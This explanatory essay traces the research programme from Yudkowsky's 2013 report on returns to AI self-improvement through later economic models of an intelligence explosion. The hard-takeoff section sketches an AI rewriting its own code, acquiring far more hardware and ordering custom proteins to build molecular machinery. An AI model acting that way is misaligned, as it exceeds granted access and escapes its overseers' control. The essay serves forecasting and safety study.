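# Measuring the returns on cognitive reinvestment: the research programme proposed in 2013 and its results

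## What did the 2013 proposal ask researchers to measure?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical chain of events in which machines design ever more capable successors until they far exceed human intelligence. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition Vernor Vinge quoted in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build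 one within the twentieth century.

Good argued that machine intelligence would increase, but he did not say how fast. A machine that can improve its own design might still find that each improvement takes more work than the last and brings less benefit, until improvement stops. The philosopher David Chalmers had named the assumption that rules this out the "proportionality thesis". It holds that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Nobody had tested it. In 2010, the researcher Anders Sandberg surveyed formal models of technological speed-up and found several for economies but a "notable lack" of any for an intelligence explosion.

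In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) set out to turn this gap into a research problem. He was an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In late 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson had debated on a blog whether an AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, which they nicknamed "foom", and in 2011 they debated it again in person. Yudkowsky described the 2013 report as a compact and, he hoped, more coherent successor to those exchanges. Hanson and Yudkowsky's book of the debate reprints it as the last chapter.

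### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky called the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement an AI obtains by using its existing gains to improve AI again. It can reinvest those gains in more or faster hardware, in software that does the same cognitive work in fewer steps on the same processors, or in a better mind design that solves problems the old design could not solve in any amount of time. Yudkowsky often grouped the last two as "improved cognitive algorithms", but his arguments depend on the difference between them. He pointed out, for example, that no number of chimpanzees matches the intellectual output of a human being.

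Yudkowsky informally ranked four cognitive investments by their returns. Adding more minds of the same kind would yield the least, making minds larger or faster would yield more, and designing better ones would yield the most. He argued on general grounds that a fast processor can simulate several slow ones working in parallel, but several slow ones cannot always simulate a fast one, and that ten people cannot do in one year what one person does in ten. He had no measurements of any of the four returns and admitted to "considerable handwaving" in comparing more researchers with bigger brains.

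The routes also differ in how long they take, which matters a great deal when returns are reinvested repeatedly. Yudkowsky compared an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. Compounded every hour, the second returns more than 6,000-fold in a year. He therefore expected an AI to rewrite its code first, rent or otherwise acquire existing computers next, and build chip factories only if everything else had stalled. The paper's title refers to microeconomics because choosing among investments by their rate of return is the ordinary subject of that field.

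He defined intelligence roughly as efficiency at steering the future towards preferred outcomes across many domains, but he did not want the question to depend on this definition, so any increase in a system's practical problem-solving ability would count. He also set aside whether governments would detect and stop a self-improving AI, and whether the AI would want to improve. He wanted researchers to first ask how fast an agent could improve if it tried as hard as possible and met no obstacles beyond those already in the world. The answer would be an upper limit on speed, and forecasters would still have to lower it to account for the factors he had set aside.

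### The multiplication factor k

Yudkowsky illustrated the core question with a number from nuclear physics, the effective neutron multiplication factor, k. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom, the split releases more neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces this way. Starting from one neutron, the nth round contains kⁿ neutrons on average. If k is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the total approaches 1/(1 − k), which is 10 neutrons for k = 0.9 and 100 for k = 0.99. If k is above 1, the total has no limit and the pile's output grows exponentially.

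The first human-made pile to sustain a nuclear chain reaction did so in a rackets court at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. Enrico Fermi had calculated that this would become possible between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks, so as layer 57 went on, the team inserted wooden rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. They then pulled one rod out six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and flattened out. Fermi then had the rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down twenty-eight minutes later.

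For this pile k was 1.0006, and the reaction grew slowly only because some of the neutrons were delayed. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come from the later breakdown of fission products rather than from fission itself. Counting only the "prompt" neutrons, which appear at once, k was 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow until the delayed neutrons appeared. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. In a nuclear explosion k might be around 2.3.

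In the analogy to AI, k represents whether each round of improvement yields enough ability to produce a larger next round, and "prompt" refers to whether a round takes days or years. An AI that must wait for new chip factories would improve slowly, like the Chicago pile's reaction, while one that can gain by editing its own code could improve faster. Yudkowsky also considered whether slow sensors and robotic hands might delay progress, since an AI that thinks quickly may still have to wait for experiments.

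Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, and he used k as a metaphor throughout his report. He never defined units for calculating it for an AI. Fermi could predict what would happen when the control rod was pulled out the last twelve inches because he understood neutrons and uranium atoms. Nobody understood as well how hard it is to improve a cognitive algorithm. Yudkowsky hoped only to learn roughly whether k was below 1, slightly above 1, or far above 1.

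### Three scenarios

If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". The argument is that most search problems grow exponentially, so exponentially more computing power produces only a linear gain. An AI that invests work w in itself then gets back log(w), and after reinvesting, log(w + log(w)). If it invests a million units, the first return is about 13.8 units (using natural logarithms), and adding those to the original million changes the next return only in the fifth decimal place. In this scenario, engineers can build an AI equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies accomplish little more than one, and humans remain cheaper for most skilled work.

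Yudkowsky knew of no one who had defended the fizzle seriously and at length, and he suspected a selection effect, since people who expect nothing to happen rarely write papers saying so. Some sceptics doubted that superintelligence was plausible at all, a view that implies no particular value of k. An economist writing for Econlib (2013), for example, agreed with Hanson that a superintelligence, if one came, would arrive gradually and in many places, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible.

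If k is slightly above 1, the outcome is "intelligence combustion". World output has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, in an economy full of intelligent agents who reinvest what they discover. On this view, a change from brains to silicon alters the speed of growth but not its character. Any single AI is small compared with an economy of seven billion people, so AI improves mainly through research across the whole economy. Growth accelerates smoothly as machines take over more of the work.

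Yudkowsky attributed this position to Hanson, adding that Hanson had not confirmed the description as fair. It is based on the history of economic growth. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted estimates of world product since two million B.C. to three successive modes of growth: hunting, farming and industry. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity Part 2*, summarising his later work, puts the jump in growth rate at about 250-fold for agriculture and 60-fold for industry. If the next transition resembled those two, an economy that now doubles every fifteen years or so would double in a week to a month, although dividing fifteen years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Yudkowsky reported Hanson's earlier range as a month to a year. Combustion is therefore also a drastic forecast, but unlike the explosion, it would be spread across the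 whole economy and leave people some time to react.

If prompt k is far above 1, the result is the "intelligence explosion" proper, also called hard takeoff, which is what Yudkowsky himself expected. He argued that nobody had ever been able to use the gains from farming, science or computers to build bigger brains, faster neurons or better neural circuitry, but that an AI could use its gains to make such improvements to itself. His main evidence that this reinvestment would bring good returns was the evolution of the hominid brain. In his illustration, an AI rewrites its software, acquires far more hardware, works out how to predict protein structures, orders custom proteins by email and uses them to build molecular machinery.

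This view comes with a prediction that one could in principle check against ordinary AI systems. Yudkowsky expected a "bottleneck or breakthrough" pattern, in which a self-improving system either stalls without outside help, as all AI systems of 2013 did, or breaks through into rapid growth. Systems making slow, steady, significant progress on themselves would be on the border between the two, which need not be wide, and would be moving towards rapid growth. He also warned that the three scenarios are points on a spectrum that combines several independent variables into one.

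### Why the historical record looked contradictory

Yudkowsky listed about a dozen existing observations that might change the odds among these scenarios, but they did not all favor the same one.

Computer chess alone supported two opposite conclusions. When a fixed chess program gets exponentially more computing power, the depth to which it can search the tree of possible moves increases only linearly. Each extra step of depth seems to add a roughly constant number of points on the Elo scale, where a given gap between two players always implies the same chance of winning. Real data from chess therefore seem to show playing strength growing logarithmically with computing power, as in the fizzle scenario.

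Chess programs, however, also improved. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played Garry Kasparov, had a rating of around 2,700 and ran on 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second. Deep Rybka 3, a later program running on an ordinary Intel desktop processor, had a rating of 3,202 and used 2.4 billion. It was rated roughly 500 points higher with about a fifth of the computation. Elsewhere Yudkowsky gives Rybka's figure as 2.8 billion, which is nearer a quarter. The comparison is rough. Rybka's rating is based on 1,251 tournament-level games, with an error of about 23 points, while Deep Blue's is an approximation. Deep Blue also did much of its searching on special-purpose chess chips, which the count of floating-point operations leaves out. Including their work would increase the share of the improvement attributed to software.

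Intel, the chip maker, had put exponentially more researcher-hours and inflation-adjusted money into each generation of processors. The processors' transistor operations per second had also grown exponentially, and had doubled faster than these inputs, so each doubling of effort produced more than one doubling of performance. Yudkowsky repeated his colleague Carl Shulman's quip that Intel does not employ 343 million people, as it might if its research staff had had to multiply along with its chips. Of all his examples, this one comes closest to a measured return on research because it compares an input with an output. Economists later wrote that comparison as an equation.

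Science as a whole looked much worse. The number of published papers doubled about every twenty-seven years, yet growth in US total-factor productivity (the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) had fallen from about 0.75 per cent a year before the 1970s to 0.25 per cent after. Yudkowsky held the cynical view that exponentially growing investment was producing a constant amount of progress each year, and he blamed the way people organise research. He acknowledged a milder explanation, that later discoveries are harder to make than earlier ones. The two explanations have opposite implications for AI, because a society of machines might escape bad institutions, but harder problems would slow it too.

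Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to pick whichever case on the list suited one's side. All the observations were true at once, so they had to describe different parts of a function with several inputs. For example, in one chess case the hardware varies while the program stays the same, and in the other the program changes. Neither curve is the law of returns to intelligence, and a useful model must reproduce both.

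### Causal models against extrapolated trends

The alternative was to choose one well-measured trend and extend it. Yudkowsky recalled meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had a chart on which Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, continued smoothly past the point where a $1,000 computer would equal a billion human brains. Yudkowsky asked why the doubling time should stay the same once such minds were designing the chips. He had already mocked this kind of forecast in *The Weak Inside View*, describing machines that think a million times faster than people but still produce chips only a hundred times faster after ten years.

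Yudkowsky's counter-calculation is just as naive in the other direction. Suppose human researchers double computer speed every 18 months, and now let the researchers run on the computers. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes 9, the next 4.5, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after 36 months. In continuous form, let y be the research time the machine researchers have experienced, and let computer speed equal eʸ. Experienced time then accumulates at the rate dy/dt = eʸ. The solution is y = −log(c − t), where c is a constant, so speed equals 1/(c − t) and goes to infinity at time c. Yudkowsky did not believe this as a quantitative forecast, since physical limits would intervene. He drew the qualitative conclusion that the 18-month doubling time depends on the speed of human engineers, and that faster engineers should beat the trend.

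Yudkowsky cited in support the Lucas critique, a 1976 argument in economics. Economists had observed a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but only while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank changed its policy, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the trade-off shifted. Robert Lucas concluded that predicting the effect of a new policy requires a model of the behaviour that produces the pattern, known as its microfoundations. Yudkowsky wanted the equivalent for cognition. A causal model of chess programs would give their strength as a function of computing resources, the cumulative time engineers had spent on the algorithms, and the engineers' own ability.

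Hanson preferred what psychologists call the outside view. People who estimate when they will finish a task by imagining its details tend to be too optimistic, and they do better by checking how long similar tasks took before. He applied this to AI by comparing it with earlier economic transitions. He argued that it is far too easy to invent new abstractions, and that they should be shown to work on familiar matters before anyone applies them to remote ones. Yudkowsky answered that outside views work for this year's Christmas shopping because it closely resembles last year's. For AI, everyone picked a different comparison. Kurzweil used Moore's law, Hanson used the transitions to farming and industry, and one online commenter proposed "beliefs in coming of a new world", with a success rate of zero. Replying to Yudkowsky's essay *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson objected that he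 had done far more than project the last few transitions forward. He wrote that inside and outside views form a continuum, and that what matters is how well grounded the abstractions are.

Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about Moore's law. Human effort produced the trend, so a forecast shouldn't ignore changes in that effort. But the terms Yudkowsky wanted to use make it hard to meet Hanson's demand for grounding. Nobody had measured the "difficulty" of chip design or the amount of "knowledge" behind it, and a model with enough unobserved curves can fit any history. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave much room for error. Recording the inputs to research as carefully as the outputs would help, because the data could then show that a causal model is wrong.

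### Three steps toward a formal model

Yudkowsky's procedure was meant to make failure possible. Anyone with a position on the intelligence explosion would write it as growth curves relating cumulative investment to output, specify which historical observations contradict which curves, and state any further assumptions, for instance that one curve must lie below another. The work would go in three steps:

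1. Formalise each existing position separately. The result shows which combinations of curves would make a given person's argument work, what that person thinks history has ruled out, and whether the argument needs any suspicious kinks.
2. Build a common model from which one can assemble all the positions, together with a table of which assumptions lead to which outcomes and which observations cause trouble for them. At this stage nobody yet judges which position is right.
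3. Produce a single best account of what is known. Researchers would define a space of models wide enough to contain something like the truth, give simpler and more regular models more prior weight, update those weights on the historical record by Bayes' rule, and read off a probability for each question. They would then alter or delete parts of the model to see how far the answers move.

He expected even a successful third step to answer only a few yes-or-no questions, without giving precise growth rates. He estimated that the whole project would take at least as much work as a doctoral thesis, and perhaps several researchers and serious funding. He also acknowledged his own bias. He expected the model to predict an explosion, and if it did not, he would probably be unable to stop himself from expecting to find a mistake in it.

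### The questions

Yudkowsky sorted the open questions by two tests, whether an answer would change anybody's policy and whether researchers could hope to get one. He put three in the group that mattered for policy and where new information seemed reasonably likely:

1. How likely is it that an AI less intelligent than humans, but better able to modify itself, will trigger an intelligence explosion? The answer determines how early to worry. He did not see how to obtain it, though he also saw no strong reason why it must stay unknown.
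2. What is the slope of the self-improvement curve near roughly human-level intelligence? Improvement might be racing ahead at that point. It might instead have used up the easy gains on the way, or human researchers might have done the work while the AI had improved itself very little. On this depends whether the world has time to react.
3. Will growth in the early stages of an intelligence explosion be relatively smooth or relatively jerky? Smooth growth would make promising but slow-growing systems less alarming.

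On three more he had already formed an opinion, but thought a formal argument valuable, and a surprising weakness in his own case more valuable still:

4. Is human intelligence the limit of the possible, so that nothing qualitatively smarter than a human can exist? He thought not.
5. Does Good's original argument hold? That is, will there be a historically unprecedented rise in intelligence that reaches strong superintelligence before it runs out of steam? He thought so.
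6. Will the explosion be relatively local, inside one AI project, or relatively global, a product of the whole world economy with many AIs trading what they learn? He leaned towards local, mainly because he expected returns high enough to turn a small lead into a decisive one. The fast progress of open-source chess programs had made him less sure.

The last three he wanted answered but expected either to lack strong data or to lie largely outside the reach of microeconomic methods:

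7. How much time remains before general progress in AI is likely to produce a successful project to build artificial general intelligence? The estimate depends on too many unknowns at once. His own median date and Shulman's were forty-five years apart.
8. How valuable are smarter researchers to an AI project, compared with a thousand times as much computing power?
9. What is the top warning sign that an individual AI project is about to enter runaway self-improvement, and what do AIs look like just before it happens?

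Question 8 is an odd inclusion among the hopeless questions. It compares how much two inputs contribute to the same output, which economists routinely estimate for factories and farms. Answering it requires only a record of what AI projects spent on each input and the results they got.

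## Who took the questions up after 2013?

When Yudkowsky announced his report, he hoped it would inspire "economists or economically literate modelers" who were interested in intelligence itself rather than in technological acceleration generally. A few small nonprofits worked on the problem first, and each changed the question. Economists eventually worked on it too, but most came to it through their own theory of growth.

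### MIRI's private mailing list

MIRI was willing to pay for work on the problem, on terms Yudkowsky set. A project had to offer a high chance of new answers relative to its cost, and MIRI had to trust the researcher not to favour any result in advance, including a neutral or uncertain one. Candidates needed some mathematical economics, or at least the ability to formulate and solve differential equations. They had to know the dangers of fitting a model with many parameters without testing it on new data. They also needed a feel for what equations mean. Yudkowsky's example was someone who hears that linear gains in intelligence always take exponentially larger brains, and asks how that fits the brain sizes of humans and chimpanzees. Candidates did not need to know the earlier debates, which were few enough to catch up on by reading them and talking to the main participants.

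MIRI set up a private mailing list for discussion and promised to circulate its own research there first. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in the *MIRI May Newsletter* of 2013 that the list would be small and open only to technical discussants, who had to apply.

The clearest public trace of the mailing list is a study by Katja Grace, whom Yudkowsky had thanked for research assistance on his report. She wrote *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* as a visiting researcher at MIRI, which released it later in 2013. It examined how fast algorithms had improved in fields such as chess and the factoring of large numbers. MIRI said it had collected the data to shed light on "intelligence explosion microeconomics", and mentioned that Robin Hanson, the project's best-known critic, had seen an early draft on the list. Grace had summarised the kind of historical data that Yudkowsky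 wanted people to test their models against, but the models themselves, the first of his three steps, were still missing.

### AI Impacts

Grace and Paul Christiano, who had also commented on the 2013 report, founded AI Impacts in 2014 to answer decision-relevant questions about the future of AI. The project was housed at MIRI and had little funding. By July 2022 it had received over $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over $180,000 from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and $75,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts* entry.

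In his newsletter, Muehlhauser had separated the question of how quickly a human-level AI would improve itself into a superintelligence, which was the subject of Yudkowsky's report, from the question of when anyone would build a human-level AI. AI Impacts' *Research topic: Hardware, software and AI* is a detailed agenda on the second question, and treats progress in hardware and software as evidence about when advanced AI will arrive. Yudkowsky had listed that question among those he wanted answered but did not expect to have strong data on.

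According to the agenda, forecasters need to know whether progress comes mainly from hardware, in which case they can learn a lot from trends in computing power about when advanced AI will come, or mainly from software, in which case they need other evidence. AI Impacts started from a model in which hardware and software can replace each other, so that poor software on a lot of hardware performs as well as good software on a little. It also listed reasons the model might fail, such as that performance might depend heavily on training data, or that the trade-off might vary too much between problems to be worth reasoning about.

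AI Impacts then proposed nine projects and gave each a rough cost in hours and a value out of ten.

| Project | Hours | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Compare models of how hardware, software and AI performance relate | 30 | 5 |
| Search for past cases of modern hardware with early software, or the reverse | 80 | 7 |
| Apply modern methods to an old problem on 1980s hardware | 2,000 | 9 |
| Apply 1970s or 1980s methods to modern problems on modern hardware | 2,000 | 8 |
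| Measure the marginal effects of hardware and software in existing records | 100 | 8 |
| Ask AI researchers which of the two drove the progress they saw | 20 | 7 |
| Search for fields where hardware stayed constant and then jumped | 80 | 4 |
| Ask AI researchers whether better hardware speeds up software research | 20 | 7 |
| Consider plausible models of that interaction | 10 | 5 |

The two projects that need the most work, about a year of one person's time each, are controlled experiments. In the first, an AI researcher takes a benchmark problem from the 1980s and solves it again on a computer of that period, ideally with about as much effort as the original researchers put in. Any improvement over their result then comes from better understanding, because the hardware is the same. In the second, somebody who knows only the neural-network methods of the 1970s or 1980s tries to match current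 results on a current machine. AI Impacts suggested using students whose education was "incomplete in the right ways".

Measuring marginal effects in existing records would take a twentieth as many hours, and AI Impacts rated it only one point below the best project. A researcher would measure how much a given Go program gains from faster hardware, use this to estimate how much of the long-run improvement in computer Go came from hardware, and credit the rest to software. Grace had already done some of this in 2013. The method becomes less reliable over long periods, because the effect of extra hardware changes and old programs often cannot use the capacity of new machines. AI Impacts said its value scores gave only a rough order and were "unworthy of being taken very seriously", so dividing them by the hours each project would take makes no sense.

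Together, the nine projects would have shown how much of the improvement in AI came from software, but not how much research it took to produce that software. Calculating the return on research requires both. A second list, AI Impacts' *Possible Empirical Investigations*, comes closer to Yudkowsky's question. It proposes estimating the past and present size of the AI field, the ratio of its spending on hardware to its spending on researchers, and how growth in the number of mathematicians, scientists and engineers compares with the rate of progress in their fields.

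Self-improvement remained a smaller item on AI Impacts' agenda. In December 2020 the group's list of key questions included how rapidly AI would develop near human level, which the field calls "takeoff speed", with two narrower questions under it. The first was whether progress would be abrupt, which is close to Yudkowsky's question about smooth or jerky growth. The group had spent years collecting examples of sudden jumps in the history of technology, a project Grace discussed on the AXRP podcast episode *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021). The second, labelled "intelligence explosion", was how much AI development would speed up once AI automated part of it. That wording is easier to work with than Yudkowsky's, because researchers can look for a speed-up in AI development without first settling what intelligence is.

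The group has since shrunk. It had four full-time staff in October 2023, and its website now lists all four among its eighteen past contributors. In late November 2026 AI Impacts, still based at MIRI, listed Grace as its only researcher, with two people in support. Its blog carried three posts between late October 2024 and January 2026, two of them about the group's survey of AI researchers. For that survey, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published AI papers. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The survey records what researchers expect, so it can't measure the returns that Yudkowsky asked about.

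### Open Philanthropy and Epoch AI

Open Philanthropy, whose website hosts a copy of Yudkowsky's report, also did its own research. In 2023 it published Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which addresses the second question on Yudkowsky's list, how steeply AI improves around human level and so how much time the world would have to react. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count Davidson's framework as an early formal model of takeoff. Neither Grace's study nor the AI Impacts agenda had provided such a model.

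Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving (Karger and Kuusela 2026), is by far the largest donor to Epoch AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022 that collects data on AI and its inputs. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving, totalling about $47.8 million. The first, in June 2022, was for $1.96 million, more than twice what AI Impacts had received by then from its three listed funders together. Of the total, $22.7 million arrived in October 2026. Carl Shulman, Yudkowsky's former colleague, gave Epoch AI $100,000 in 2023.

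Epoch gets most of its money from grants and donations. It has also done work for or with Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so it has financial ties to some of the companies whose progress it measures. Epoch says it cares deeply about being able to publish what it believes to be true, whoever paid for the research.

Epoch AI took up the problem AI Impacts had outlined, which was to separate the effect of better software from the effect of more hardware, and applied it to modern machine learning. Researchers in its *AI software progress* programme track how the computation models need to reach the same capabilities falls over time. Some of the programme's recent work addresses self-improvement directly. In November 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that the debate over a software-driven intelligence explosion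 rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to get better evidence. In July 2026 Phil Trammell argued that even millions of automated researchers might be limited by how well they can divide, coordinate and recombine their work. Yudkowsky had made a similar point when arguing that better minds are worth more than additional ones.

### Forethought and the economists

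Davidson later moved to Forethought, a research group that published a series of reports on the intelligence explosion in 2025. In March of that year, he and Daniel Eth asked whether automating AI research would cause a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their own software quickly without more hardware. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then asked how quick and how big one would be. The references in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) include two more Forethought titles, one on three types of intelligence explosion and one on whether the need to retrain models from scratch would block the software kind. The software kind is the "prompt" case in Yudkowsky's nuclear analogy. Forethought asked whether Good's argument holds in that case, and how far the process would go before it slowed.

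By 2025, economists were working on how better researchers compare with a thousand times as much computing power, a question on which Yudkowsky had expected no strong data. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assembled records for four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 and estimated how easily research labour can replace computing power. However, they measured the amount of research labour, while Yudkowsky had asked about its quality.

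In 2026 both of them joined seven other economists, including Trammell, in writing *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* for the newly formed Elasticity Institute. Funding came from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and employs Whitfill and the lead author, Tom Cunningham. In a July note (METR 2026), Whitfill and Cunningham said they took up the subject for forecasting. METR assesses the risks of AI development and wants to know whether the growth in capabilities will accelerate.

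The economists' central question, which is very close to Yudkowsky's, is how much more capable the next generation of models becomes when the present one becomes one unit more capable. They also ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They ask this rather than use "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term, because some people apply that term to any feedback and others only to full automation. In their paper, an "intelligence explosion" means that capabilities become infinite in a finite time, a far more extreme event than Good described.

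Cunningham and colleagues trace their literature to a 2017 paper on AI and economic growth by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, and to Davidson's framework. They credit Yudkowsky with popularising, and perhaps coining, the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and cite his work from 2001 and 2008, but not his 2013 report. They quote Good's prediction and reply that diminishing returns or bottlenecks could prevent an explosion, the doubt that Yudkowsky's report set out to resolve. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) does cite the 2013 report, but the economists seem to have arrived at the same problem largely by themselves.

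Cunningham and colleagues take from growth theory a measurable counterpart to Yudkowsky's factor k. They express each link in the feedback loop as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. This approach narrows the range of evidence, and they cite nothing on the evolution of the hominid brain, which was central to Yudkowsky's case.

These groups also overlap a good deal. Trammell works for Epoch, Whitfill and Wu have both written for it, and Davidson wrote a 2026 paper on feedback loops in innovation with Basil Halperin, another of the nine economists. They use much of the same data. Any agreement between their estimates is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

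The subject now has a much wider following. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Davidson, Eth and others. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic hold the data that the economists need most. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how fast algorithms improve inside the companies, how much of the technical progress AI itself produces, and how research spending divides among people, data and computing power. AI Impacts had listed the ratio of hardware spending to researcher spending among the questions that might be relatively easy to resolve, but in 2026 the economists still counted the division of research spending among their biggest unknowns.

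## How can a return on research be written so that data can test it?

Yudkowsky's chip calculation, in which the doubling time shrinks from 18 months to 9, then 4.5, and so on, leaves out how much harder each generation of chips is to design than the last. He argued that any smooth "difficulty curve" that fits the past produces an explosion once the researchers run on computers. A curve steep enough to prevent one would wrongly imply that human engineers had improved chips more slowly than exponentially. By his argument, there would be no explosion only if chips became much harder to design just as AIs took over the work. Testing this required an equation that included difficulty.

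### Bostrom's recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did so a year later in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort spent on improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, which is high when a lot of effort achieves little. Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential, and if it rises steeply enough, growth slows.

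Nobody could estimate anything with this formula as it stood. Intelligence and optimisation power had no units, and the only way to find recalcitrance was to divide one by the other. Recalcitrance could also take any value at any time, so the formula would fit every possible history of AI. A testable version needs a rule for how recalcitrance changes as the system improves.

### The Jones equation

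Economists already had such a rule. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe how research raises a country's productivity, and others have since applied it to computer hardware, crops and medicine, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, recount. It reads:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

The left side is the growth rate of A, meaning its increase per year as a fraction of its present level. The symbols are:

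- **A** is the efficiency of the technology. For AI software it could be the amount of useful work a program gets out of a fixed amount of computation.
- **E** is research effort at a given moment, for example the number of researchers at work.
- **θ** (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- **β** (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, then each time A doubles, the same effort produces half the growth rate it did before. If β is 0, improvements never get harder.
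- **λ** (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps at any one moment. If λ is 1, twice the researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times the researchers to do that, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

Multiplying both sides by A turns this into Bostrom's formula, with E^λ as optimisation power and A^(β−1)/θ as recalcitrance. Recalcitrance is then a power function of A, whose exponent we might be able to estimate from data.

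The quantity that matters most is the ratio r = λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort. Suppose effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be too, and the growth of E^λ has to cancel the decline of A^(−β) exactly. This requires λ times the growth rate of effort to equal β times the growth rate of efficiency, so:

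r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of E

If r = 2, for example, research effort that grows by 5 per cent a year sustains efficiency growth of 10 per cent a year. Equivalently, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

### Why the threshold is 1

Full automation means that the technology does its own research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* represents this by setting E = cA, where c is the stock of computing power that runs the AI researchers. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers do twice as much research. Substituting this into the Jones equation gives:

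(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

The sign of the exponent λ − β determines how A grows. If λ is greater than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and in the equation A reaches infinity at a finite date. If r is 1, A drops out of the right side and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each gain in efficiency adds less to research than the next gain requires, and growth slows.

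The same equation gives how long each doubling takes. When A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If λ = 1, then β = 1/r, so each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before at r = 1.2, and about 1.15 times as long at r = 0.83, Epoch AI's central estimate for a chess program. The table shows the results when λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 18 months.

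| Returns to research | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (r infinite) | 0.5 times as long | about a day | 3 years | 3 years |
| r = 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6.4 months | 9.4 years | 13.7 years |
| r = 1 | the same | 18 months | 15 years | no finite total |
| r = 0.83 | 1.15 times as long | 65 months | 31 years | no finite total |

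The top row is Yudkowsky's chip model. It is so explosive because it is the special case of the Jones equation in which improvements never get harder to find.

The rows on either side of the threshold differ much less at first. Three doublings take about four years at r = 1.2 and a little over five at r = 0.83, so for some time an observer could easily mistake one for the other. An r below 1 is a much milder outcome than the "intelligence fizzle" of 2013, in which reinvestment all but stops producing gains. At r = 0.83, efficiency still rises about a thousandfold in 31 years and never reaches a ceiling. The neutron factor k also has its threshold at 1, but the reaction in a uranium pile with k above 1 grows only exponentially, which corresponds to r = 1 in the Jones equation.

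The pace depends on λ as well as r. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1 and r is still 1.2, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the one before, and the whole series takes nearly 27 years instead of 13.7.

Trammell and Korinek note in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that basic physics prevents any real quantity from becoming infinite, and that even exponential growth cannot last forever. They treat such growth curves as descriptions of a path an economy might follow for a while, until it runs short of something like land or energy.

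The substitution E = cA rests on two assumptions with opposite effects. The first is that computing power stays fixed, which makes the threshold harder to pass than it would be if AI companies kept buying chips. The second is that thought is the only input to research. This makes the threshold too easy to pass, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and better software may not reduce that need.

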